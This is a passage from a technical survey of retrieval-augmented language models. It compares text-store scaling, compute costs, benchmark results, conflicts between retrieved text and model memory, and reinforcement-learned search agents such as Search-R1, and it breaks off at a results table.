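| Natural Questions | 26.6 | 34.6 | 34.6 |
| MMLU | 45.8 | 48.3 | 49.3 |
| MedQA | 36.6 | 38.5 | 39.4 |

Scores on TriviaQA and Natural Questions kept rising as the store grew to its full size, and perplexity on web text and scientific papers kept falling. MMLU scores also rose steadily, but MedQA results were mixed. A larger store never made a smaller model outscore a larger one on either exam.

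Pythia-1B with a store of 100 billion tokens matched Pythia-12B without one on two sets of factual questions, TriviaQA and Natural Questions. This is stronger evidence that a text store can replace parameters than RETRO's evidence, which rested on perplexity, because the small model gave as many correct answers as the large one.

The reduction in training computation is also large. Pre-training takes about $6ND$ operations. Embedding a store takes about $2N_eR$, where $N_e$ is the size of the passage encoder, since each stored token needs only a forward pass. Training Pythia-12B on 300 billion tokens takes about $2.2\times10^{22}$ operations. Training Pythia-1B on the same text and embedding the store with a 177-million-parameter encoder takes $1.8\times10^{21}$, about a twelfth of that, and embedding the store accounts for only 2% of this smaller total.

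Pythia models stayed near chance on MMLU even at 12 billion parameters, and the text store barely helped them. OLMo models, which were trained on more and better text, benefited from it. A model apparently needs little training to copy a fact from a passage, but more to use a passage to answer an exam question.

*When Retrieval Doesn't Help* (2026) reports an even clearer limit in biomedicine. Retrieval raised the average score across seven datasets by at most 1.18 points, and models with about 70 billion parameters consistently did better than those with 7 or 8 billion, whichever text store they used.

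### Trading store size for model size

*Less LLM, More Documents* (Ning, Kong and colleagues, 2025) varied both the store and the model. It divided 264 million web pages into 12 equal parts and tested Qwen3 models with one or more parts as the store. The table gives exact-match scores on Natural Questions.

| Model | 1 part | 2 parts | 5 parts | 12 parts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion | 23.7 | 28.3 | 30.2 | 31.3 |
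| 4 billion | 28.5 | 32.3 | 34.4 | 34.9 |
| 8 billion | 30.2 | 33.4 | 35.4 | 35.8 |
| 14 billion | 32.5 | 34.7 | 37.1 | 37.7 |

The 4-billion-parameter model overtook the 8-billion-parameter model when given a store twice as large. The smallest model tested, with 0.6 billion parameters, needed six parts of the store to catch up with the 1.7-billion-parameter model. The larger model also gains from a larger store, so it stays ahead when both have equal stores. A larger store can therefore make up for a smaller model only if the developer would otherwise have used a smaller store or none.

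Ning and colleagues also found that the larger store helps because the retrieved text contains the answer more often. The models' success at using such text stayed about the same as the store grew.

### Looking up text the model has already seen

A text store can help a model by supplying new information or by making old information easier to use. To separate these effects, Fang, Voice and colleagues (2025), in *Reusing Pre-Training Data at Test Time is a Compute Multiplier*, let five models retrieve from the datasets they were trained on. To express the benefit as a compute multiplier, they fitted a curve to the models' MMLU scores without retrieval and used it to estimate how much training compute a model without retrieval would need to match each score achieved with it.

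| Parameters | Training tokens | MMLU alone | MMLU with retrieval | Compute multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6.4 billion | 147 billion | 48.7 | 60.6 | 5.3 |
| 12.6 billion | 252 billion | 60.2 | 69.4 | 7.2 |
| 23.3 billion | 503 billion | 66.2 | 74.1 | 4.7 |
| 36.8 billion | 786 billion | 71.1 | 77.8 | 4.2 |
| 77.8 billion | 1,573 billion | 76.3 | 81.9 | 2.9 |

The average multiplier is 4.86, but it falls to 2.88 for the largest model. The 2.88 is an extrapolation, since none of the models had that much training. The preceding figure has direct support, because the 36.8-billion-parameter model with retrieval outscored the 77.8-billion-parameter model without it, even though the larger model used over four times the computation.

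The smaller models had trained on only part of the data, so some of the retrieved text was new to them. Fang and colleagues therefore rebuilt the exact text that the smallest model had trained on and used only that text as the store. The model scored 58.6 on MMLU with this store, compared with 48.7 without retrieval and 60.6 with the full store, so over 80% of the gain came from text it had already trained on. Removing documents that overlapped with the test questions made little difference on MMLU.

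Training on a document evidently doesn't make all of its contents available later. Fang and colleagues suggest that retrieved text may also prompt extra processing, because retrieval helped more in science and mathematics (an average multiplier of 6.2) than in the humanities (2.5).

The best text for training isn't necessarily the best text for retrieval. Models trained on the web collection DCLM scored 53.4 on MMLU, while models trained on another collection, FineWeb-Edu, scored 42.9. But Llama 3.1 8B scored about the same when it retrieved text from either collection, with 76.4 for DCLM and 76.6 for FineWeb-Edu.

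### A scaling law for training and lookup

These studies used too few models, or models too different from each other, to show how the value of a store changes with training. Singh, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *To Memorize or to Retrieve*, trained OLMo-2 models from scratch at six sizes, from 30 million to 3 billion parameters, on up to 100 billion tokens of DCLM. Their stores held up to 20 billion tokens from the same collection. They shuffled the text once and built every store from the beginning of it, so each larger store contained all the smaller ones. Each question came with five retrieved passages.

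They tested the models on nine sets of questions and measured the perplexity of the correct answer per character. For each set, they fitted the formula

$$L=\underbrace{A\Big(\frac{N}{10^9}\Big)^{-\alpha}+B\Big(\frac{D}{10^9}\Big)^{-\beta}+L_0}_{\text{without a store}}-\underbrace{C\Big(\frac{N}{10^9}\Big)^{-\delta}\Big(\frac{D/N}{10}\Big)^{-\zeta}\log\Big(1+\eta\frac{R}{10^9}\Big)}_{\text{gain from the store}}.$$

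The first two terms shrink as the model and its training data grow, and $L_0$ is the perplexity that remains however large they get. $C$ sets the overall size of the gain. The exponent $\delta$ is positive if smaller models gain more, and $\zeta$ is positive if models with less training per parameter gain more. Because of the logarithm, each doubling of the store adds the same amount to the gain once the store is reasonably large. $\eta$ sets how early the gain begins.

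On Natural Questions, $\delta$ is 0.604 and $\zeta$ is 0.258. With the same number of training tokens per parameter, a model with 136 million parameters therefore gains 3.3 times as much as one with a billion. Cutting training from 20 tokens per parameter to 5 raises the gain by a factor of 1.4. Both exponents were positive on seven of the nine sets.

The formula predicted results for unseen combinations of model and training data with an average error of 6.3%. A simpler version, in which the gain depends only on the store, had an error of 7.0%, so letting the gain also depend on model size and training improves the predictions only modestly.

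A store with one token per parameter ($R=N$), such as a billion tokens for a billion-parameter model, gave a median of 91% of the largest observed gain. But this ratio is probably not special, because a formula using $R/N$ fitted the data only about as well as one using $R$.

Singh and colleagues also compared stores of unseen text with stores of training text, using their three largest models. Training text gave 72 to 92% of the gain that unseen text did. The advantage of unseen text was greatest for lightly trained models and mostly disappeared with more training. Because both stores came from the same web collection, the "unseen" documents probably repeated many facts from the training text. The comparison therefore probably understates the advantage of storing new information.

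Their result agrees with that of Fang and colleagues. Together, the two results mean that developers mostly don't have to choose between training a model on text and letting it retrieve that text. They can train on all of it and still use it for retrieval, since holding some back from training adds little.

### When does a stored token replace a training token?

To put training and lookup on one scale, Singh and colleagues calculated how many training tokens each stored token saves. If $D_{\text{eff}}$ is the amount of training that would give the same result without a store, the saving is

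$$\sigma=\frac{D_{\text{eff}}-D}{R}.$$

For example, suppose a model trained on 20 billion tokens with a 1-billion-token text store does as well as one trained on 24 billion tokens without a store. Each stored token then replaces four training tokens on average.

The saving, $\sigma$, passes one at a median of about five training tokens per parameter (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 6.4). On Natural Questions, it is 0.23 at about one training token per parameter, 2.7 at ten and 13.6 at a hundred. Most models of practical interest are trained well past the five-token threshold. Fang and colleagues used about 20 tokens per parameter, and Pythia-1B was trained on 300.

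Extra training brings less and less improvement, so even a small gain from retrieval becomes equivalent to a lot of training. The rise in $\sigma$ therefore doesn't mean that the store helps more. On CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday-knowledge questions, $\sigma$ averages 678, mostly because more training would have helped so little. $\beta$ there is only 0.087, so halving the part of the perplexity that depends on data takes about 2,900 times as much data, compared with about seven times on Natural Questions.

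### Why likelihood and accuracy disagree

Retrieval lowered the perplexity of the correct answer more for smaller models, but it raised accuracy more for larger and more heavily trained models. When Singh and colleagues refitted the formula to error rates on six multiple-choice sets, both $\delta$ and $\zeta$ were negative on all six.

An invented example shows how this can happen. A small model gives the correct answer a probability of 0.01 and a wrong one 0.03. A passage on the topic raises these to 0.04 and 0.06, so the model still chooses the wrong answer even though the correct one's probability has quadrupled. A larger model starts with 0.30 for the correct answer and 0.33 for the wrong one, and the passage changes these to 0.40 and 0.30. The correct answer's probability rises by only a third, but the model now chooses it.

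To find where the disagreement begins, Singh and colleagues used an intermediate score, the Brier loss. It is $\sum_j(q_j-\mathbf{1}[j=y])^2$, where $q_j$ is the share of probability the model gives to option $j$, $y$ is the correct option, and $\mathbf{1}[j=y]$ is 1 when $j=y$ and 0 otherwise. On five of the six sets, the exponents for this score had the same signs as those for accuracy. The disagreement therefore comes from comparing the correct answer with the other options, rather than from the final step of picking one.

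A likely explanation is that small models pick up the topic of a passage but can't use its details to tell the options apart. That would also fit Pythia's failure to benefit on MMLU. Accuracy matters more to a developer who needs correct answers, but the accuracy results leave out Natural Questions and SimpleQA, where the models' scores hardly changed. A store should be most useful for these kinds of questions.

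### Do the gains level off?

Singh and colleagues found early saturation, while Shao and colleagues saw no obvious saturation at 1.4 trillion tokens. These findings conflict less than they appear to, because the two studies tested almost entirely different ranges of store size. Singh and colleagues' largest store has 20 billion tokens, and the smallest in Shao and colleagues' MassiveDS experiments has about 14 billion.

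| Study | Models | Stores | Text per question | Main scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shao and colleagues | 1 to 13 billion parameters | 14 billion to 1.4 trillion tokens | 3 passages of 256 words | Correct answers; perplexity of running text |
| Singh and colleagues | 30 million to 3 billion | Up to 20 billion tokens | 5 passages of 900 tokens | Perplexity of the correct answer |
| Ning and colleagues | 0.6 to 14 billion | 22 to 264 million web pages | 8 short extracts | Correct answers |

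The logarithmic formula is compatible with both findings. Going from 1 billion to 1.4 trillion tokens takes about ten doublings, which by the formula would add half as much again as the first billion. This extrapolates far beyond the data, but it shows how a curve can flatten early and keep rising. Shao and colleagues plotted store size on a logarithmic axis, where equal gains from each doubling look like a steady climb.

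Their results also suggest diminishing returns. In a separate comparison of retrievers, Llama-2 7B scored 33.2 on Natural Questions and 49.2 on MMLU with a random tenth of MassiveDS, and 34.6 and 49.3 with the full store. If the settings were otherwise the same, the other 1.3 trillion tokens improved the scores very little. Ning and colleagues found that, at about four or five parts, the improvement from adding another became hard to distinguish from noise.

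The choice of metric also matters, because near-copies of the test text in a larger store can keep lowering perplexity, as they did for RETRO. When Shao and colleagues removed overlapping documents more strictly, the perplexity gains shrank considerably but did not disappear. Scores on Natural Questions barely changed.

A store's contents can matter more than its size. On Natural Questions, whose answers come from Wikipedia, a Wikipedia store of a few billion tokens did as well as all of MassiveDS. On TriviaQA, which draws on more varied sources, MassiveDS did 4.4 points better. Lyu, Duan and colleagues (2025), in *Frustratingly Simple Retrieval Improves Challenging, Reasoning-Intensive Benchmarks*, filtered their web text from 894 billion words to 172 billion and added textbooks, papers and other sources. The resulting store, CompactDS, raised Llama 3.1 8B's score on MMLU Pro, a harder version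 of MMLU, from 39.8 to as much as 53.1. The combination did better on average than any single source.

Weak retrieval may also have caused some of the early saturation. Singh and colleagues used no reranker, and they found that passages were often on the right topic but lacked the answer. Five full passages also come to 4,500 tokens, more than the models' limit of 4,096. Shao and colleagues tested how much better passage selection could improve results by using the correct answers to choose passages, and scores rose well above those from an ordinary reranker. No one has tested Singh and colleagues' models with a trillion-token store, so it is uncertain how much each difference contributes.

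### Saving training tokens is not the same as saving money

A stored token and a training token don't cost the same. Embedding one takes $2N_e$ operations and training on one takes $6N$, so a store saves computation only if

$$\sigma>\frac{N_e}{3N}.$$

Singh and colleagues used an encoder with 8 billion parameters, so to offset the computation used to embed it, each stored token must replace 2.7 training tokens for a 1-billion-parameter model and 89 for a 30-million-parameter model. For the smallest model, embedding the largest store took 12 times as much computation as training. Shao and colleagues used a much smaller encoder, so a stored token has to replace only 0.06 training tokens for a 1-billion-parameter model.

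The cost of answering questions comes on top. Emadi (2026), in *When does a scaling result justify a different allocation?*, writes the total cost of a system as the cost of building it, updating it and answering every query. If the average query costs the same throughout, the total for $Q$ queries is

$$C_{\text{total}}=C_{\text{build}}+C_{\text{update}}+Q\,C_{\text{query}}.$$

Suppose a 20-billion-token store improves Singh and colleagues' 1-billion-parameter model as much as doubling its 100 billion training tokens would. Doubling them would take another $6\times10^{20}$ operations, and embedding the store takes $3.2\times10^{20}$, so the store saves $2.8\times10^{20}$. But encoding the question and processing the passages adds about $1.2\times10^{13}$ operations per query, which cancels the saving after roughly 23 million queries.

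The comparison also depends on how large a model the store replaces. Fang and colleagues increased parameters and training data together, so 2.88 times the computation corresponds to a model about 1.7 times as large. If retrieval makes the input more than 1.7 times as long, the smaller model uses more computation to process it than the larger model would use on the question alone. Adding one passage to a 100-token exam question is enough to exceed that limit. When Pythia-1B replaces Pythia-12B, the input can grow about twelvefold before the smaller model uses as much computation as the larger one.

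Fang and colleagues got their largest multiplier, about 11 for Llama 3.1 8B, by running the model several times with different documents and taking a majority vote, which moves even more of the work to query time. Voting without retrieval gave a multiplier of 2.1, and retrieval with a reranker but no voting gave 3.6.

Memory also limits how large a text store can be. According to Lyu and colleagues, MassiveDS searches take minutes unless the system has over 12 TB of working memory. CompactDS needs 456 GB, and its searches take under a second, because it keeps compressed vectors in memory to find candidates and reads the full vectors from disk only to rerank them.

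## How do the designs compare on accuracy and on updating what they know?

Nearly all of these designs have a published score on Natural Questions, so that dataset allows the widest, though rough, comparison. The table gives exact match (EM) scores on the test questions, from papers published between 2020 and 2023. Model sizes are for the reader or generator alone.

| Design | EM | Model size | Passages read | What the retriever learned from |
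|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed-book T5 | 36.6 | 11 billion | None | – |
| REALM | 40.4 | 110 million | 5 | Unlabelled text, then answers |
| DPR with an extractive reader | 41.5 | 110 million | Up to 100 | Marked passages |
| RAG | 44.5 | 400 million | 50 | Marked passages, then answers |
| RETRO | 45.5 | 7.5 billion | 20 | Marked passages |
| Fusion-in-Decoder (FiD) | 51.4 | 770 million | 100 | Marked passages |
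| EMDR² | 52.5 | 220 million | 50 | Unlabelled text, then answers |
| RETRO++ | 54.1 | 9.5 billion | 1 in the input, the rest through cross-attention | Marked passages |
| FiD with attention distillation | 54.7 | 770 million | 100 | Marked passages, then the reader's attention |
| Atlas | 64.0 | 11 billion | 40 in its 64-example version | Unlabelled text, then answers |

Izacard and Grave first published a score of 54.4 for FiD with distillation, and Izacard and colleagues later listed 54.7. The difference doesn't matter here because a score near 50% on the 3,610-question test set has a standard error of about 0.8 points. REALM and DPR are also too close to rank, as are RAG and RETRO, and FiD and EMDR², since the scores in each pair are only about one point apart.

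### Which differences come from the design?

The safest conclusion is that having a store helps, since every system with one beat the much larger closed-book T5.

The order of REALM, DPR and RAG is less informative, because Balachandran and colleagues later brought REALM level with RAG without changing its design.

FiD beat RAG by 6.9 points. Judging by Sachan and colleagues' controlled comparison, joint reading probably accounts for about half of that gap. The rest could come from the larger reader, T5 itself or the extra passages.

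RETRO probably scores low for its size because of how the retrieved text reaches its decoder. RETRO++, which moves one passage into the decoder's input, beat NVIDIA's own version of RETRO by 13 points. No other large difference in the table comes so clearly from a single change in architecture.

Training the retriever on feedback from the reader, as EMDR² and attention distillation do, raises accuracy by two or three points. Both methods keep FiD's reader, so these gains come from training rather than architecture.

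Atlas also has an FiD reader, so the reader's design can't explain why Atlas scores 9.3 points higher than FiD with distillation. Atlas's reader is 14 times as large and learned to use retrieved text during pre-training. Izacard and colleagues also kept lists and infoboxes in Atlas's main Wikipedia store, whereas Karpukhin and colleagues had removed them from DPR's. No experiment separates the effects of these differences, but size alone is unlikely to explain the lead, because the 3-billion-parameter Atlas did nearly as well.

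Even the date of the store matters. Izacard and colleagues fine-tuned Atlas with five snapshots of Wikipedia:

| Training questions | Dec. 2017 | Dec. 2018 | Aug. 2019 | Dec. 2020 | Dec. 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 44.7 | 45.1 | 44.1 | 44.0 | 41.3 |
| All | 63.2 | 64.0 | 62.4 | 61.1 | 59.6 |

The accepted answers in Natural Questions date from around the time of the 2018 snapshot, so a system can lose points for giving up-to-date answers. For example, the accepted answer for when Ireland last beat England at Twickenham is 2018, although Ireland won there again in 2022. Using a store three years newer therefore lowers the score by 4.4 points. Most systems in the first table used the 2018 snapshot, so this hardly affects their order.

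### Beyond short answers

KILT also tests the designs on fact checking, dialogue, entity linking (matching names to Wikipedia pages) and slot filling (supplying facts about an entity). For fact checking, it uses a version of FEVER that includes only claims Wikipedia supports or refutes. The table compares the 11-billion-parameter Atlas with the best of the other systems Izacard and colleagues list.

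| Task | Score | Atlas, 64 examples | Atlas, full training set | Best other system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fact checking (FEVER) | Accuracy | 87.1 | 93.5 | 92.2 |
| Slot filling (T-REx) | Accuracy | 58.9 | 85.1 | 87.7 |
| Slot filling (Zero Shot RE) | Accuracy | 74.9 | 80.8 | 83.7 |
| Entity linking (AIDA) | Accuracy | 66.5 | 90.6 | 89.9 |
| Natural Questions | EM | 43.6 | 61.3 | 61.2 |
| HotpotQA | EM | 34.7 | 50.6 | 40.5 |
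| TriviaQA | EM | 76.4 | 84.0 | 84.6 |
| Dialogue (Wizard of Wikipedia) | F1 | 15.5 | 21.6 | 20.6 |

Atlas led on five of the eight datasets, but its lead exceeded 1.3 points only on HotpotQA. Five of the scores in the last column come from another FiD system, by Hofstätter and colleagues, so this reader design also works well on tasks other than question answering. On entity linking, Atlas barely beat GENRE, a model that generates the page's title without reading any passages.

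With only 64 examples, Atlas lost 6 points on fact checking but 26 on T-REx and 24 on entity linking. The last two tasks probably take more examples to learn because the model must give names in exactly the form the dataset uses, while fact checking only requires choosing between two labels.

How much retrieval helps also depends on the task. With 1,024 examples and a 3-billion-parameter reader, Atlas scored 44.9 on Natural Questions, compared with 10.7 for a closed-book T5 with the same pre-training text. On FEVER, the scores were 90.2 and 75.3, and on dialogue they were 17.9 and 16.5. The dialogue score measures the words a reply shares with one reference reply. A good reply can use different words, so it is a poor test of whether retrieval made replies more accurate.

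### Test questions that repeat training questions

A system can answer many Natural Questions test questions by remembering its training data. *Question and Answer Test-Train Overlap in Open-Domain Question Answering Datasets* (Lewis, Stenetorp and Riedel, 2020) found that 63.6% of the test answers also occur as answers in the training set. Annotators also compared each of 1,000 test questions with up to 50 training questions that had similar answers, and 32.5% of the test questions had the same meaning as a training question. For TriviaQA, the answer overlap was 71.7% and the question overlap was 33.6%.

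Of 100 pairs of repeated questions examined, 81 differed by only a word or two, as in "who plays max voice in a goofy movie" and "who does max voice in a goofy movie". The table gives EM on Natural Questions for each kind of question. The last row is for a program that finds the most similar training question and returns its answer.

| System | All | Repeated question | New question, familiar answer | New question, new answer |
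|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed-book T5, 11 billion | 36.6 | 77.2 | 22.2 | 9.4 |
| DPR | 41.3 | 69.4 | 34.6 | 19.3 |
| RAG | 44.5 | 70.7 | 34.9 | 24.8 |
| FiD | 51.4 | 71.3 | 48.3 | 34.5 |
| Most similar training question | 26.7 | 69.4 | 7.0 | 0.0 |

T5 did best on repeated questions and much worse than the retrieval systems on new ones. It scored 15 points below FiD overall, but 25 points below when both the question and the answer were new. The overall scores therefore understate how much a store helps. They also understate FiD's lead over RAG, which is under a point on repeated questions and about 10 to 13 points on the others.

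The last column reflects how rare an answer is as well as whether it is new, because answers missing from the training set tend to be rarer. The ranking can also change with the dataset. On TriviaQA questions whose answers weren't in the training set, DPR scored 31.6 and RAG 29.2, although their overall scores were only about a point apart.

### Common and rare entities

Natural Questions is also mostly about well-known subjects. In *When Not to Trust Language Models*, Mallen and colleagues (2022) built PopQA to cover obscure ones as well. They used templates to turn 16 types of Wikidata facts into about 14,000 questions, such as who directed a given film. They measured a subject's popularity by the monthly views of its Wikipedia page.

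Without fine-tuning or retrieval, the strongest of the ten models tested, OpenAI's GPT-3 davinci-003, answered 35% of the questions correctly. On the 4,000 questions about the least popular subjects, it scored 19%, hardly better than the 15% and 16% of models with 6 and 20 billion parameters. The additional knowledge in larger models was mostly about popular subjects. Retrieval helped with the obscure ones. On these, a 2.7-billion-parameter model given one passage retrieved by Contriever outscored davinci-003 without retrieval.

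The next table sorts the questions by whether davinci-003 answered correctly with and without Contriever's top passage.

| Result | Share of questions | Passage contains the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Right both times | 24% | 83% |
| Right only with the passage | 17% | 88% |
| Right only without it | 10% | 14% |
| Wrong both times | 49% | 11% |

Retrieval raised accuracy by seven points overall, but it also turned a tenth of the answers from right to wrong, mostly when the passage didn't contain the right answer. Using the passage only when it helped would have given 51% accuracy. Mallen and colleagues approximated this by retrieving only for subjects below a popularity threshold, which they set separately for each type of fact. Their best version, which combined Contriever with passages the model wrote itself, scored 46.5%, 5.3 points more than the best method that treated all questions alike.

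These results are for models from 2022 that read a single passage. PopQA's templated questions are also simpler than real questions, and Mallen and colleagues acknowledge that their findings may not carry over to those.

### Where these benchmarks stand in 2026

Researchers still use Natural Questions, TriviaQA and PopQA in 2026, often to compare small models trained from scratch, as Singh and colleagues and Feldman and colleagues did. They also commonly alter the passages to test whether a model follows the altered text, as in *FIDES* (2026).

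Newer benchmarks cover problems that these datasets leave out. *EvidentialRAG* (2026) lists CRAG, ConflictBank and ConflictQA, which test changing evidence, disagreement between sources, and text that contradicts the model's memory. *DRAGged into Conflicts* (2025) introduced CONFLICTS, a benchmark that labels search results by the reason they disagree, which affects how the model should answer. It should rely on the most recent source when asked how many people have been on the International Space Station, but present the main views neutrally when asked whether humans are fundamentally good. Search agents have their own benchmarks, and no single dataset seems to have become as central as Natural Questions was around 2020.

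### Swapping the store

Designers of retrieval models also promised easier updates, and tests of RAG and Atlas support this. Lewis and colleagues made one store from Wikipedia as of December 2016 and another from December 2018. They then asked the same trained RAG model about 82 political offices that had changed hands in between, with questions such as "Who is the President of Peru?" RAG named 70% of the 2016 leaders correctly with the 2016 store and 68% of the 2018 leaders with the 2018 store. When the stores were swapped, it named only 12% of the 2016 leaders and 4% of the 2018 leaders. The 2016 names it still got right may have come from the 2018 store rather than the model's weights, since a 2018 article may still mention a former president.

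Izacard and colleagues ran a larger test with questions from TempLAMA, a set of facts that change over time, such as the footballer Theo Walcott's club, which was Arsenal in 2017 and Everton in 2020. They fine-tuned Atlas on 248 questions with the answers for one year and tested it on 806 others. The table gives the percentage of its answers that were correct for each year.

| Year of training answers | Year of store | Correct for 2017 | Correct for 2020 |
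|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 2017 | 57.7 | 1.5 |
| 2017 | 2020 | 10.2 | 53.1 |
| 2020 | 2017 | 50.1 | 4.2 |
| 2020 | 2020 | 3.5 | 60.5 |

Swapping the text store alone changed most answers. Closed-book T5 has no store to swap, and it scored only 3.6 on the 2020 answers even after fine-tuning on answers from 2020, probably because its pre-training text was older.

Even after the swap to the 2020 store, the version of Atlas fine-tuned on 2017 answers gave an outdated answer 10.2% of the time, compared with 3.5% for the version fine-tuned on 2020 answers. Both versions used the same store and test questions, so the difference comes from fine-tuning. Atlas may have memorised old facts or learned to pick the older of two facts in a passage.

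### When weights and text disagree

To see which source wins in a conflict, Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues (2021), in *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering*, edited the passages. For a question about whom the US fought in the First World War, they replaced "Germany" with "Taiwan" throughout the passage. They used only questions that the model had answered correctly before the edit. If $p_o$ is the share of questions for which the model still gives the original answer and $p_s$ the share for which it gives the substitute, the memorisation ratio is

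$$M_R=\frac{p_o}{p_o+p_s}.$$

In one test on Natural Questions, a T5 reader trained with one retrieved passage per question gave the original answer 17% of the time, the substitute 47%, and some other answer the rest of the time. $M_R$, the original answer's share of the first two groups, was therefore 27%. On edited versions of the reader's own training questions, the ratio rose from under 15% at 60 million parameters to at least 50% at 11 billion. It was also higher when the training passages were less relevant, presumably because the reader had learned not to rely on them.

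Training on edited passages largely fixed this. When Longpre and colleagues added these passages to the training data, with the substitute as the correct answer, the ratio on training questions fell from 29.5% to 2.6%. Accuracy on ordinary questions with unfamiliar answers rose from 32.9% to 40.0%.

Training with more passages also helps a model follow edited text. In *Rich Knowledge Sources Bring Complex Knowledge Conflicts*, Chen, Zhang and Choi (2022) replaced the answer with a substitute wherever it occurred in FiD's 100 passages. FiD gave the original answer 2.4% of the time and the substitute 64.5%, so the original made up 3.6% of the cases where it gave either one. With five passages, that share was 4.8% for FiD and 15.3% for RAG. FiD's joint reading of the passages may explain part of the gap between the two systems, but they also have different generators, and FiD's passages contained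 the right answer more often.

When Chen and colleagues replaced the answer with a substitute in a random half of the passages that contained it, FiD gave the original answer 52% of the time and the substitute 25%. They conclude that the model uses its memory when the passages are evenly split. The edited passages may also favour the original answer, because the rest of their text still fits it better. FiD's tendency to give the original answer weakened when the substitute was more realistic.

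FiD relies on the retrieved passages but often fails to account for negation in them. In another test, Chen and colleagues negated every sentence containing the answer, for example by changing "won" to "did not win". FiD still gave the original answer 71% of the time.

Results from 2026 vary even more. *FIDES* reports that, with ordinary prompting, Llama-2 13B followed altered passages 61 to 69% of the time and Llama-3 70B 74 to 76%, depending on the dataset. In *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, Jeripity Venkata (2026) put a single false sentence before each of 450 PopQA questions. Claude Sonnet 4.6 followed it 99% of the time and GPT-5.5 98%. These rates fell to 85% and 84% when the models answered first and then saw the sentence as a new source. Models kept their own answers more often for popular subjects; for obscure ones, those answers may have been only guesses.

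The instructions in the prompt had an even larger effect. When told to use their own knowledge, the models followed the false sentence only 6 to 71% of the time.

In *Memory vs. Context?*, Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026) ran similar tests on 31 open models. They gave each model a false statement, such as "The capital of Poland is London", and then asked about the same fact. Larger models relied more on memory, as Longpre and colleagues had found, although the Llama results in *FIDES* show the opposite. Further training after pre-training made Qwen3 models rely on memory less and Ministral-3 Instruct models rely on it more. Changing only the wording of the question shifted the share of answers from memory by up to 95 percentage points in one model. Replacing the false statement with a coherent passage of about 120 tokens made every model follow the text more often.

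So whether a model answers from its weights or from the text varies, and a result from one prompt may not hold for another. The facts that most need updating may also be the hardest to override. *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (2026) reports that text is less likely to change a model's answer about facts that change often, and that how often a fact changes predicts this better than its popularity does. Jeripity Venkata found no such effect in PopQA, but PopQA's facts are mostly stable, such as the director of a film.

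A model that follows retrieved text can give a wrong answer in place of a correct one when the passage is false or irrelevant, as happened with a tenth of the PopQA questions.

### What does deleting text remove?

Deleting a passage and its vector from the store stops the retriever from returning that passage, but other passages may contain the same fact. In a test of FiD by Chen and colleagues, an average of about 17 of the 100 retrieved passages contained the answer. They replaced it with a false answer in all but the few passages that had received the most attention. With three passages left intact, FiD still gave the original answer 69% of the time, and with just one, 41%. If the other passages had been deleted instead, FiD would probably have given the original answer even more often.

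Deleting a document from the store may not remove a fact, because the model's weights may hold it as well. RAG sometimes answered correctly when none of its passages contained the answer. REALM, Atlas and RETRO all pre-train on text that is also in their stores. Chen and colleagues traced most of the answers FiD remembered to fine-tuning, so a model can retain a fact from its training questions and answers after the documents are deleted.

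Deleting a fact is most reliable when it comes from private documents that none of the models have trained on. Even then, the owner has to remove every passage that contains or implies the fact, along with any saved vectors, cached encodings and logs.

Izacard and colleagues estimated that 2.8% of MMLU's exam questions appeared in the web pages in Atlas's store. When they removed passages suspected of containing those questions from the search results and ran the model again, its score fell only from 56.4 to 55.8. But Atlas had also been pre-trained on those web pages, so it may still have remembered some of the answers.

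## Why do current systems put retrieved text in the prompt, and what survives of the other designs?

Current language models usually receive retrieved text in their prompts. *BrowseComp-Plus* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2025) notes that Gemini, Claude Opus, OpenAI's o3 and open models such as gpt-oss all access retrievers through tool use. The model writes a request, and a program outside the model runs the search and adds the results to the prompt.

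Several developments favoured putting retrieved text in the prompt, and it is hard to say which mattered most. Leading models are mostly decoder-only, so they have no cross-attention to handle retrieved text separately, but a passage can be added to their input. Instruction tuning trained them to follow requests such as "answer from these documents", and InstructRetro's decoder did just as well without its retrieval encoder when the text was in its prompt. Many of the strongest models are available only through an API, so outside developers can't add layers to them. Context windows also grew, from a few passages in REPLUG's time to a million tokens in the model DeepSeek describes in *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026).

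Putting retrieved text in the prompt also lets the model control when it searches and what it searches for. RETRO searches at fixed intervals, whether or not more text would help, but a model that writes its own queries can skip the search, or search again after reading the first results.

### Search as a repeated action

To find out where the director of *Jaws* was born, a search agent can first look up the director and then search for Steven Spielberg's birthplace. Fusion-in-Decoder (FiD) searches only once, so that search has to return both facts.

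Developers can prompt a model to search, but Jin, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Search-R1*, argue that models don't reliably search well without training. Training a model to imitate good searches would require many examples, which are expensive to collect. They instead used reinforcement learning, where the model tries its own searches and training makes the successful ones more likely.

One attempt at a question goes like this:

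1. The model writes out some reasoning, then a query between two special markers.
2. The program stops the model at the closing marker, runs the search and inserts the top three passages between another pair of markers.
3. The model continues from there. It can reason further, search again or write an answer between a third pair of markers.
4. The attempt ends with an answer or when the model reaches its limit on actions. If the model produces neither a query nor an answer, the program inserts a sentence telling it to rethink.

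The reward is 1 if the answer exactly matches an accepted one and 0 otherwise. Nobody labels good queries or relevant passages.

Training uses PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm. Let $\rho_t$ be the probability that the current model gives token $t$, divided by the probability it had when the model made the attempt. Let $A_t$ be the advantage, an estimate of how much better the attempt turned out than expected at that point. Training then maximises the average over attempts of

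$$\frac{1}{\sum_t I_t}\sum_t I_t\,\min\big(\rho_t A_t,\ \text{clip}(\rho_t,\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\,A_t\big),$$

where $I_t$ is 1 for tokens the model wrote and 0 for retrieved tokens. The clipping limits how far one update can go. If $\epsilon=0.2$ and a useful token's probability has risen from 0.2 to 0.3, the ratio is 1.5, but the objective counts it as 1.2, so there is nothing to gain from raising it further. A separate penalty keeps the model close to its starting point.

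Without the mask $I_t$, a correct answer would also reward the model for making the retrieved passages more probable, although the model didn't write them.

Jin and colleagues trained the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 on Natural Questions and HotpotQA, with a 2018 copy of Wikipedia as the store. The table gives exact match (EM) scores on some of their seven test sets, including Bamboogle, whose questions require more than one fact to answer.

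| Method | Natural Questions | TriviaQA | PopQA | HotpotQA | Bamboogle | Average of seven |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
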